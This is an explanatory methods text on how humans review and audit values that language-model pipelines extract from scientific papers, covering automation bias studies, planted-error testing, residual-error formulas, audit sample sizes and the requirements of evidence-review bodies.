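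The experiment also differs from a real review in ways unrelated to expertise. Four of the seven values that counted towards the score were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57%, not far below the 66% to 68% that participants achieved. In a decent pipeline, perhaps one value in ten is wrong, and attention may drop when errors are that rare. The task also covered only ten tables, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge may be too few for fatigue to show. Real reviewers may therefore do worse than these participants on easy errors late in a long session, even if they do better on hard ones.

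### When suggestions make people more confident

Reviewers often can't tell that a suggestion has influenced them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had at least 350 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations, for example with the reasons speakers gave for getting vaccinated. Some crowdworkers saw labels that a language model had suggested, and others worked without help.

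The suggestions didn't save time. In the main experiment, people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions that measured basic understanding.

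People's labels moved strongly towards GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. Without suggestions, the majority choice of five people included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. The label for speakers who based their decisions on data went from 4 of the 200 excerpts to 19, so a social scientist counting reasons for vaccination would have reached a different conclusion from the same conversations.

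This also affects how a team measures accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels, but 0.79 when the same answers were scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A reference standard made by correcting a pipeline's output would inflate the pipeline's score in the same way. Agreement between two reviewers is also weak evidence of accuracy if both saw the same suggestion. When suggested labels were already highlighted, all five people agreed 38% of the time, compared with 8% without suggestions.

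These labels were matters of judgement, and the model's suggestion may sometimes have been better. The effect should be much smaller for a sample size printed in a table. The experiment is a fairly close comparison for a field such as "type of control condition", where experts disagree.

Compulsory checkpoints may not prevent this kind of deference. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a literature review system in which a researcher must approve the search strategy, the selected papers and the final report. Each checkpoint needs only a single confirmation. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 users rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (35%) gave a high rating, 22 were neutral and 19 gave a low one.

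Islam and colleagues measured stated trust and did not observe whether anyone skipped a check. Some users may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the compulsory ones. The study also didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so it can't show that the trust was misplaced. Users who trusted unchecked output more also expected to save more time, though the correlation was modest (0.30). The study is mainly useful as a warning against treating a completed approval step as proof that someone has read the source.

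### Source passages or a model's explanation

Reviewers need help finding the evidence, and the kind of help strongly affects which errors they miss. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on SCILIRE, compared three checking aids in a study of 162 crowdworkers. The participants checked 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made the wrong ones plausible.

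One group had the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. A third saw a model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The first two error rates below are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Overcorrection | 9% | 16% | 2% |
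| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The error rates follow from accuracy and acceptance. Accuracy counts right answers that people accepted and wrong answers that they rejected, while acceptance counts all accepted answers, right or wrong. Accuracy minus acceptance is therefore the share of all answers that were wrong and rejected, minus the share that were wrong and accepted. In the group with the full article, this difference was 14.2 percentage points. Wrong answers made up 30% of all answers, so people rejected 22.1 points' worth and accepted 7.9, which means they accepted 26% of the wrong answers.

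People who read explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the drop in their ability to catch errors was large and statistically significant. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and confidence was almost identical, so a team that looked only at those two measures would choose the explanations because they were fastest.

If the same error rates held for a pipeline that returned 1,000 values, 100 of them wrong, reviewers with the full article would accept about 26 wrong values and flag about 155 values for a second look. With passages, they would accept about 19 wrong values and flag about 225 values. With explanations, they would accept about 60 wrong values and flag about 60 values. Reviewers would therefore catch the most errors with passages but also create the most extra work, partly because people seem to reject an answer when the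 passages don't contain enough to confirm it.

The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers prompted the same model that had extracted the answers to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes objected. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The design is still realistic, because many tools show a model's reasons for its own output. An explanation that set out the evidence without a verdict might do less harm.

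Irons and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis that separated simple fields, such as the location of a study, from those that required a list or a summary. The aid made no difference to accuracy on simple fields, but on the others, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. The researchers conclude that passages are a good compromise for simple checks and that the full source may be better for complex ones. This is the most direct evidence available on what to show reviewers, although professional curators reading scientific papers might behave differently from the public reading news.

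*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier work that helps explain the result. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A highlighted sentence makes a sample size easy to check. To check a point in a plot, the reviewer still has to read the marker against the axis, which is the same work as extracting the value. An explanation makes this easier only if it shows the axis limits and the marker that the pipeline used.

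### Why more research can reinforce a wrong answer

Even people who do look for evidence may favour information that supports what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. In the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

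After the research, participants were even more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, including when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research did help a little. Later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but the effect remained. A list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, didn't improve accuracy. In the end, participants got 73% to 74% of the questions right, about the same as ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer.

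A reviewer of extracted data could make the same mistake. Someone looking for support for "M1, 250 hours, 90.5" will find that the paper describes M1, that M1 was stored for 250 hours and that its conductivity started above 90. Each detail makes the row seem more credible, but none of them confirms the 90.5. A better instruction is to find what the paper reports for M1 at 250 hours and then compare that with the extracted value.

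The first experiment, with 192 people and an older model, tested a different remedy. Half of the participants read a model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This didn't raise their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. That improvement comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it offers some support for showing reviewers the competing values when models disagree.

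### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three versions with 199 people who had to make meals lower in carbohydrates. In the first, they chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates 75% of the time.

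| Condition | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with a plain explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing made no difference to overall performance, but it recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. The experiment also tested a warning displayed when the AI was uncertain, which did not help significantly more than an explanation alone. Showing triage flags to reviewers may therefore not help much, even if the flags are useful for choosing which values to check.

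Later findings are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly those who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to extraction, in which people create data from documents with a model's help. Its designs had people first read the document, highlight relevant text or formulate an answer. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites this work as evidence that forcing may even worsen automation bias. People also often find the designs that work best frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

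The review software could hide the pipeline's value until the reviewer has entered their own reading from the paper. This amounts to extracting the field independently and takes almost as long, so it makes sense only for some fields. It should work better than the first estimates did in the confirmation bias experiments, because those participants were answering difficult questions from memory, while a reviewer who has just read the plot has evidence to compare with the machine's number.

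### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

A team can test how well its reviewers catch wrong values by adding known errors to the data they check. Beck and colleagues propose placing such items throughout a task, seeing whether people detect them, and adapting the task to the results. Stewart-Evans and colleagues used planted errors to test a model as a checker, and a team can test a person the same way.

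Suppose a team plants 40 errors and a reviewer catches 30, a rate of 75%. If the reviewer also found 60 real errors, there were probably about 60/0.75 = 80 in total, which leaves about 20 undetected. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%, so about 10 to 40 real errors might remain.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In the emissions experiment, a team that planted only mistyped numbers would have concluded that its reviewers caught 82% of errors, even though they missed most of the values that did not fit a definition. The baseline test is the best source of errors to plant because it shows which ones the pipeline makes. The team should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error and plant missing rows by deleting some correct ones. The software must record every change so that it can restore the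 true values before anyone exports the table.

### A review procedure

Only Beck and colleagues and Irons and colleagues tested people on supposedly extracted values. Below, "analogy" marks steps that rest on results from other tasks or on reasoning from related results.

1. Choose reviewers who know the field definitions, and include someone who did not build the pipeline. Beck and colleagues found that people missed most definition errors and that sceptics caught more errors, but they did not compare experts with novices or developers with outsiders. (Analogy)

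2. Before opening the pipeline's table, list the groups, time points and outcomes that the paper reports, then look for missing rows. Omissions were the most common error in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, even after a person had checked the data. Nobody there tested this remedy. (Analogy)

3. For simple fields, show the value beside the source passage, with the full paper one click away. For fields that combine information from several places, start with the full paper. Leave out any model-written argument that the value is right. The evidence is the comparison by Irons and colleagues, with members of the public and news articles.

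4. Ask separately whether the number matches the source, whether it belongs to this row and whether it meets the definition. The catch rates in the emissions experiment show that these are different problems, but the experiment did not test separate questions. (Analogy)

5. For fields that need judgement and for a sample of values from plots, have the reviewer enter a reading before the software reveals the pipeline's value. The support comes mainly from the meal experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, and later results are mixed. (Analogy)

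6. Let reviewers flag an error with one click and have someone else enter the correction. The emissions experiment showed that required typing makes people accept more errors. Dividing the work between two people is a recommendation that Beck and colleagues did not test.

7. Mix flagged values with some unflagged ones and hide the flags during the check, so that reviewers don't treat a missing flag as a sign that the value is right. (Analogy)

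8. Plant errors of each important kind and track undercorrection throughout the review. If a reviewer's catch rate falls, shorten the sessions or have someone else recheck the recent work. Don't use the reviewer's confidence as a substitute, because in the checking-aid experiment it stayed the same when error detection collapsed. The value of planting errors in an extraction review is an inference from how such tests work elsewhere. (Analogy)

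9. Don't use the reviewed table as a reference standard. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people's labels moved far towards the model's suggestions. (Analogy)

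## Deciding how much to check

A team can plant errors to measure what share of wrong values its reviewers catch. It can combine that share with the pipeline's error rate and the share of errors that triage flags to estimate how many errors will remain in the finished table. For a large dataset, the best plan is probably to check the flagged values and the most important fields, then measure the remaining errors with a blind random audit. If a conclusion depends on only a few dozen numbers, people should check every one.

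### The errors that remain after review

The residual error rate is the share of values still wrong after all human review:

residual error rate = e(1 − fd) + a

Here e is the pipeline's error rate, f is the share of its errors that are among the values people review, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers fix. The last term, a, is overcorrection, the share of all values that reviewers change from right to wrong.

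The 804 cancer-trial entries in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* contained 114 errors, so e is 14.2%. The confidence labels and source flags covered 93 of these errors, so f is 0.82. The table does not account for overcorrection.

| Share of flagged errors that reviewers fix (d) | Errors fixed | Errors left | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
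| 1.00 | 93 | 21 | 2.6% |
| 0.77 | 72 | 42 | 5.3% |
| 0.31 | 29 | 85 | 10.6% |

The two lower values of d are the rates at which crowdworkers tested by Beck and colleagues noticed errors in emissions data. They noticed about 77% of values from the wrong year or scope and 31% of values that broke a definition. Specialists who check cancer trials may do much better. But d could also be lower than these rates, because it counts only errors that a reviewer both notices and corrects, while the crowdworkers only had to notice them.

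The formula helps a team decide where extra effort is worthwhile. Suppose reviewers fix 77% of the errors they see and wrongly change 2% of the correct values (the 2% is invented for illustration). If they check only the flagged entries, and there are 247 of them (the higher of the two workloads estimated earlier), about 45 errors remain in the full set of 804 entries. Checking all 804 would leave about 40. The gain is small because the 557 unflagged entries contain only 21 errors, and reviewers would fix about 16 of them while introducing about 11 new ones. Raising the catch rate on the flagged entries from 77% to 90% would remove 12 more errors without adding any entries to check.

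A team can also start from a target error rate. A 5% target allows 40 errors in the table, so reviewers would have to fix 74 of the 93 flagged errors, or 80%. A 2% target allows only 16 errors, which reviewers could not reach by checking flagged entries alone, because 21 errors have no flag. The team would need better flags, a better pipeline or some checking of unflagged entries.

### Auditing a random sample

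The formula gives an estimate, and d in particular may be wrong if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones. An audit measures the residual error rate directly. After the review, an auditor goes back to the papers and re-extracts a random sample of the values in the finished table.

The auditor should extract the values without seeing the table. An auditor who only verifies the existing values will miss errors for the same reasons the reviewers did, and so underestimate the error rate. If 5.3% of the values are wrong and the auditor catches 77% of the errors, the auditor will measure an error rate of 4.1%. At a catch rate of 31%, the measured rate will be 1.6%. The real catch rate may be even lower, because one person has already missed these errors.

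Blind auditors make mistakes too, so a third person should settle each disagreement, as in the baseline test.

The auditor should also work only from the paper. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines cases in which a language model fills a gap in a document from memory, and it separates whether a label is true from whether the text supports it. Suppose the membrane paper never states the storage temperature and the pipeline enters 80 °C, which happens to be right. An auditor who looked the membrane up in a database would pass the value, but one who read only the paper would record "not reported" and discover that the pipeline guesses missing values and may get the next one wrong.

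The sample has to cover the whole table, including unflagged values and empty cells, because the measured error rate depends on which values are checked. In *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for neutron scattering experiments, a second model pass flagged 32 of 69 wrong values and 30 of 224 correct ones. As a result, 52% of the flagged values were wrong, compared with 16% of the unflagged ones and 24% of all the values compared. The project's first human review favoured flagged facts, while a later one sampled at random, so their error rates are not comparable.

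#### How many values to audit

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent values contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. An audit that finds no errors in 300 values supports the claim that at most 1% of the table's values are wrong.

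Each error the auditor finds raises the number of values needed for the same claim:

| Errors found | Values needed for a bound of 1% | Values needed for a bound of 3% | Values needed for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 475 | 160 | 95 |
| 2 | 630 | 210 | 125 |
| 3 | 775 | 260 | 155 |

The team has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding values until the result looks good produces a bound that is too low. Statisticians have developed methods for audits that can stop at any point, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) is a recent example.

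#### Sampling by field

A table can have a low average error rate even if one field has a high one. In the data of Ren and colleagues, perfect review of the flagged entries would leave 1.7% of the results for whole trial populations wrong, but 6.9% (6 of 87) of the entries for overall survival in subgroups of gastric cancer patients. *SciLitBench* found high accuracy for fields such as the year of publication and much lower accuracy for fields that need interpretation. In one of its tests, only 4 of the 33 papers that reached extraction had every evaluated field right. Most values can still be right when so few papers are entirely correct. For example, if a paper has six fields and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, about 12% of papers will be entirely correct.

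A team should therefore draw a separate sample for each important field, but the number of values to check grows quickly. If an auditor spreads 300 values over ten fields and finds no errors, the upper bound on each field's error rate is 3/30, or 10%. It makes more sense to audit 300 values in the one or two fields on which the conclusion depends and perhaps 60 in each of the others.

#### When values come from the same paper

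The 3/n rule assumes independent values. It becomes weaker when the sample contains several values from the same paper and errors tend to occur together, as they do when the pipeline misreads an axis. Survey statisticians describe the loss with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sampled values per paper, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same paper. With ten values from each of 30 papers and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 300 values carry as much information as about 107 independent values, so the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. If each paper's values are either all correct or all wrong, the 300 values count as only 30, and the bound is 10%.

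Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations of emissions tables. That would raise the bound only to 1.25%, but values read from plots probably cluster more. Sampling one value per paper avoids this clustering if the project has enough papers.

To find missing rows, the auditor also has to extract some randomly chosen papers in full, including a few that the pipeline rejected.

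### How much error a project can tolerate

A wrong value in a list of membranes for laboratory testing may waste one experiment, which itself exposes the mistake, but a wrong event count in a medical meta-analysis may influence treatment for years before anyone notices. Xu and colleagues found the errors in published reviews of side effects only because they checked the original trials.

The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Imagine a dataset of 400 conductivities with a true average of 80 mS/cm:

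- If every value is off by 5 in a random direction, the average typically moves by 5/√400 = 0.25.
- If every value is 5 too high, the average is 85, and adding more papers doesn't help.
- If one value of 92 becomes 9,200 because parsing dropped an exponent, the average rises to about 103, although 99.75% of the values are correct.

The dropped exponent does the most damage but is the easiest to find, since a simple range check would flag it. The constant shift is more dangerous because no single value looks odd. A team can tolerate more errors of the kinds it could still find later, for example by following each value's link to its source. But once other researchers have merged the data into their own datasets, a correction may never reach them.

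Random errors can also be harmful. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that small, nearly random errors mainly weaken estimated relationships, while large, systematic errors give wrong estimates however much data there is. If the storage temperatures in a dataset have a standard deviation of 10 °C and the pipeline adds random errors with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the estimated effect of temperature on conductivity loss shrinks to 10²/(10² + 5²) = 80% of its true size.

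No accepted error threshold exists, but Cochrane's planned platform study has chosen one. Its team distinguishes major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions, from moderate errors and inconsequential differences. According to slides by Gartlehner and colleagues, the study will drop a tool if major errors exceed 3%, or 2.5% at the confidence limit. In the earlier comparison with Claude, two people made major errors in 2.7% of elements, which is close to the 3% threshold.

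The same study will drop a tool whose recall is below 90%. Both teams in the earlier comparison (86.5% and 89.4%) would have failed, if the two studies measure recall in the same way. The threshold comes from a survey of expectations, which may explain why it is so strict. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) summarises 92 responses and gives 95% as the accuracy expected of AI data extraction, while careful pairs of reviewers have reached about 85% in experiments. Some respondents were confused by the questions. The survey also found support for using AI as long as its errors don't change a review's findings, which is a more sensible standard than a single percentage.

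A team can test how much extraction error is acceptable by rerunning the analysis with plausible errors added. If the main result still holds when 5% of the values are wrong in the ways an audit found, a residual error rate of 5% is probably acceptable for that result.

### Correcting an estimate with a validation sample

A team that needs only an average or a trend can leave most of the errors in the table and correct the estimate instead. *Measurement with Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains how to do this. The team runs the pipeline on all the papers, has experts extract data from a random sample of them, and uses the differences between the two sets of results to estimate the pipeline's bias.

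Suppose a dataset covers 2,000 membranes, and the team wants their average conductivity after 500 hours of storage. Experts extract the value for 200 randomly chosen membranes.

| Average conductivity (mS/cm) | Pipeline | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 membranes | 83 | not measured |
| The 200 sampled membranes | 82 | 77 |

On the sampled membranes, the pipeline's values are 5 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 83 − 5 = 78. The general formula is:

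corrected average = pipeline's average over all values + average of (expert's value − pipeline's value) in the sample

The experts' average of 77 is also a fair estimate, but less precise. Judging by the pipeline's values, the sampled membranes seem to conduct slightly worse than the rest (82 against 83), and the correction accounts for this. If the standard deviation is 20 for the conductivities and 6 for the differences between the experts' and the pipeline's values, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.6 for the experts' sample alone and ±0.8 for the corrected average.

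The benefit depends on how closely the pipeline's values follow the experts'. With n expert values, N values in total and a correlation ρ between the two sets, Dell and Rambachan give the effective sample size as:

effective sample size = n × N / (n + (N − n)(1 − ρ²))

In the example, the correlation ρ is about 0.95, and the 200 expert values combined with the pipeline's output give an estimate as precise as about 1,100 expert values would alone. If ρ were 0.5, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 260 expert values, and the pipeline would hardly have helped.

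This correction is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which extends to regressions and other estimates. The basic form requires every value to have the same chance of entering the expert sample. Design-based supervised learning also allows unequal chances, as long as the team knows them. The team can then use experts' time efficiently by checking more of the doubtful values, and still get an unbiased result.

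The same weighting works for an audit. Suppose a table has 200 flagged and 1,800 unflagged values. The auditor checks 100 flagged values and finds 40 errors, then checks 90 unflagged values and finds 2. Each flagged value in the sample represents two values in the table, and each unflagged one represents 20. The estimated total is 40 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 120 errors, or 6% of the table. Without the weights, the error rate would seem to be 42/190, or 22%.

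#### When the correction fails

The method works only if the sampled values resemble the rest after the team accounts for how it chose them. Suppose half of the conductivities come from tables and are correct, while the other half come from plots and are 10 units too high. The pipeline's average is 5 units too high. If the experts check only values from tables because tables are quicker to read, they will find no bias, and the team will publish the wrong average with more confidence than before the check.

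The correction also fails if some values can never enter the sample. Dell and Rambachan give the example of researchers labeling only texts that contain certain keywords. Sampling only from rows that the pipeline returned creates the same problem in data extraction. Experts can't correct for papers or rows that the pipeline missed unless they also sample papers directly.

Errors in the experts' answers carry over into the estimate, so the experts should extract blind, as in an audit.

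A sample from another project is a poor substitute because the pipeline may make different errors there, and running more models isn't reliable either. In a companion lecture, *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (2026), Dell and Rambachan describe a test where language models assigned policy areas to 10,000 bills from the US Congress. Changing the model or the prompt changed the size and statistical significance of the results, and sometimes reversed their sign. Different models and prompts also tended to make the same errors, so averaging their answers would not have removed the bias. Dell and Rambachan conclude that the cleanest approach is still a small sample labelled by experts under a careful rubric.

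*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends a validation sample of 5–10% of the documents. A fixed percentage can mislead because precision depends mainly on the number of expert values. For 20,000 papers, 5% is 1,000, which is ample for most purposes, but for 200 papers it is 10, which is too few to estimate a bias with any confidence.

Finally, the correction fixes the estimated average but leaves every wrong value in the table, so it doesn't help a chemist who looks up a single membrane.

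### What review bodies require

Organisations that publish or use evidence reviews all require human oversight, but most leave open how many values a person must check. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. If they are unsure how a tool will perform, they may need to pilot it in their own review.

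The joint position supports the RAISE guidance. In their slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish validation, which tests whether a tool will work for a particular review, from verification, which checks whether its outputs are correct. They list data extraction among the tasks that require validation within the review, so a good score in someone else's paper isn't enough. They also call for separate data to develop and evaluate prompts, and acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what level of performance is good enough.

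RAISE allows three decisions about a tool: proceed, proceed with safeguards, or do not proceed. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise teams to consider not proceeding if they cannot monitor or audit the outputs. A commercial tool that returns a finished table without sources or version numbers could fail on this point even if it is highly accurate.

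Cochrane's Rapid Reviews Methods Group is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) state that review authors should not fully automate any step and that a human must verify all AI outputs. They cite a review in which AI tools got 4% to 31% of extractions wrong (median 14%). They concede that human oversight is fallible too, but consider it essential. Under this rule, a team can't accept high-confidence values unchecked, however good its audit. It is a little surprising that the strictest wording applies to rapid reviews, which accept other shortcuts to save time.

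NICE evaluates treatments for the health service in England. Its statement *Use of AI in evidence generation* (August 2024) requires companies and others who submit evidence to use AI to augment human involvement, not replace it. They should validate their methods, declare how they used AI and what people contributed, and report the risks they found and how they addressed them. The statement describes data extraction by language models as less well established than their use in searching and screening, but much of the evidence on extraction is newer than the statement.

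Flagged review with a blind audit seems compatible with the joint position and RAISE, provided that the team validates the pipeline on its own papers and reports what people did and did not check. But an editor could read "human oversight" more strictly, so a team is safer describing the plan in the protocol and asking the editor before it starts. These documents cover evidence reviews and health assessments, so a team that builds a materials dataset has to set its own standard.

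### Records and repeat audits

The joint position asks authors to report the name and version of each AI tool, the dates of use, its purpose, the evidence that it works, its limitations and any interests they have in it. Where practical, they should also share the prompts, outputs, data and code. Someone who wants to repeat the extraction or judge its error rate needs more detail:

- the exact model version, its settings, and the versions of the parser, prompts, schema and coding rules
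- the source passage or figure for every value
- the pipeline's original value, every later change, who made it and why
- which values people checked, how the team chose them and what the reviewers could see
- the reviewers' catch rates on planted errors, by kind of error
- how the team drew the audit sample, how many values it contained per field, and the errors found
- the auditor's blind answers and the decisions on disagreements

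With these records, a team that finds a wrong value can look for others with the same cause. If the parser dropped an exponent in one paper, the team can search for every paper that the same parser version processed.

An audit's results apply only to the pipeline and the type of paper it tested. The team needs a new audit after any change to the prompt, the parser, the triage threshold or the model version, even if the provider presents the new version as a minor update. New types of paper, such as scanned articles, papers in another language or papers that report results mainly in plots, need their own sample. New reviewers don't change the pipeline's error rate, but they may catch a different share of its errors, so the team should test them on planted errors before relying on them.

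After a change of model or prompt, a team can save time by rerunning the agent on papers it has already audited. The experts' answers are still valid if the field definitions are the same, so the team only needs to check changed values that have no expert answer. Some changes will be chance differences between runs, which the team can measure by running the old version twice. The planned Cochrane study will run each fully automated task ten times in a day for this purpose, according to Gartlehner and colleagues. Once a team has used the audited papers to improve its prompts, it has to draw new papers for the next audit.

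### Checking everything or checking samples

The best argument for checking everything is that auditing a sample shows roughly how many values are wrong but not which ones. If 1% of a table with 20,000 values is wrong, 200 errors remain, and someone may later use one of them to choose a dose or a material. In a small review, a single error can also change the result. A meta-analysis of 12 two-group trials needs only 48 numbers, an event count and a group size for each group. Two people can extract these independently in a few days at most, so sampling would save almost no time. Checking everything also satisfies the strictest rules, and people who read every paper notice problems that no field in the schema covers, such as two articles that report the same patients.

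The argument for sampling is stronger for large tables. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article needed about 46 seconds per correct judgement. At that speed, checking 20,000 values takes about 250 hours. A blind audit of 300 values takes 15 hours, even at three minutes each. Reviewers who check everything spend much of their time on values that are already right, where any change they make introduces an error. Among the 804 entries, the unflagged ones contained at most one error per 26.

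Reviewers often leave errors in the values they check, as the evidence on undercorrection shows, though people who favour checking everything tend to assume that checked values are correct. Those who favour sampling tend to assume that the remaining errors are scattered and small, which is justified only if the audit covers each important field and enough different papers. A sensible compromise is to check every value that directly supports a main conclusion, check flagged values elsewhere, and audit a random sample of the whole table. A team that checks everything also needs the audit to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed.
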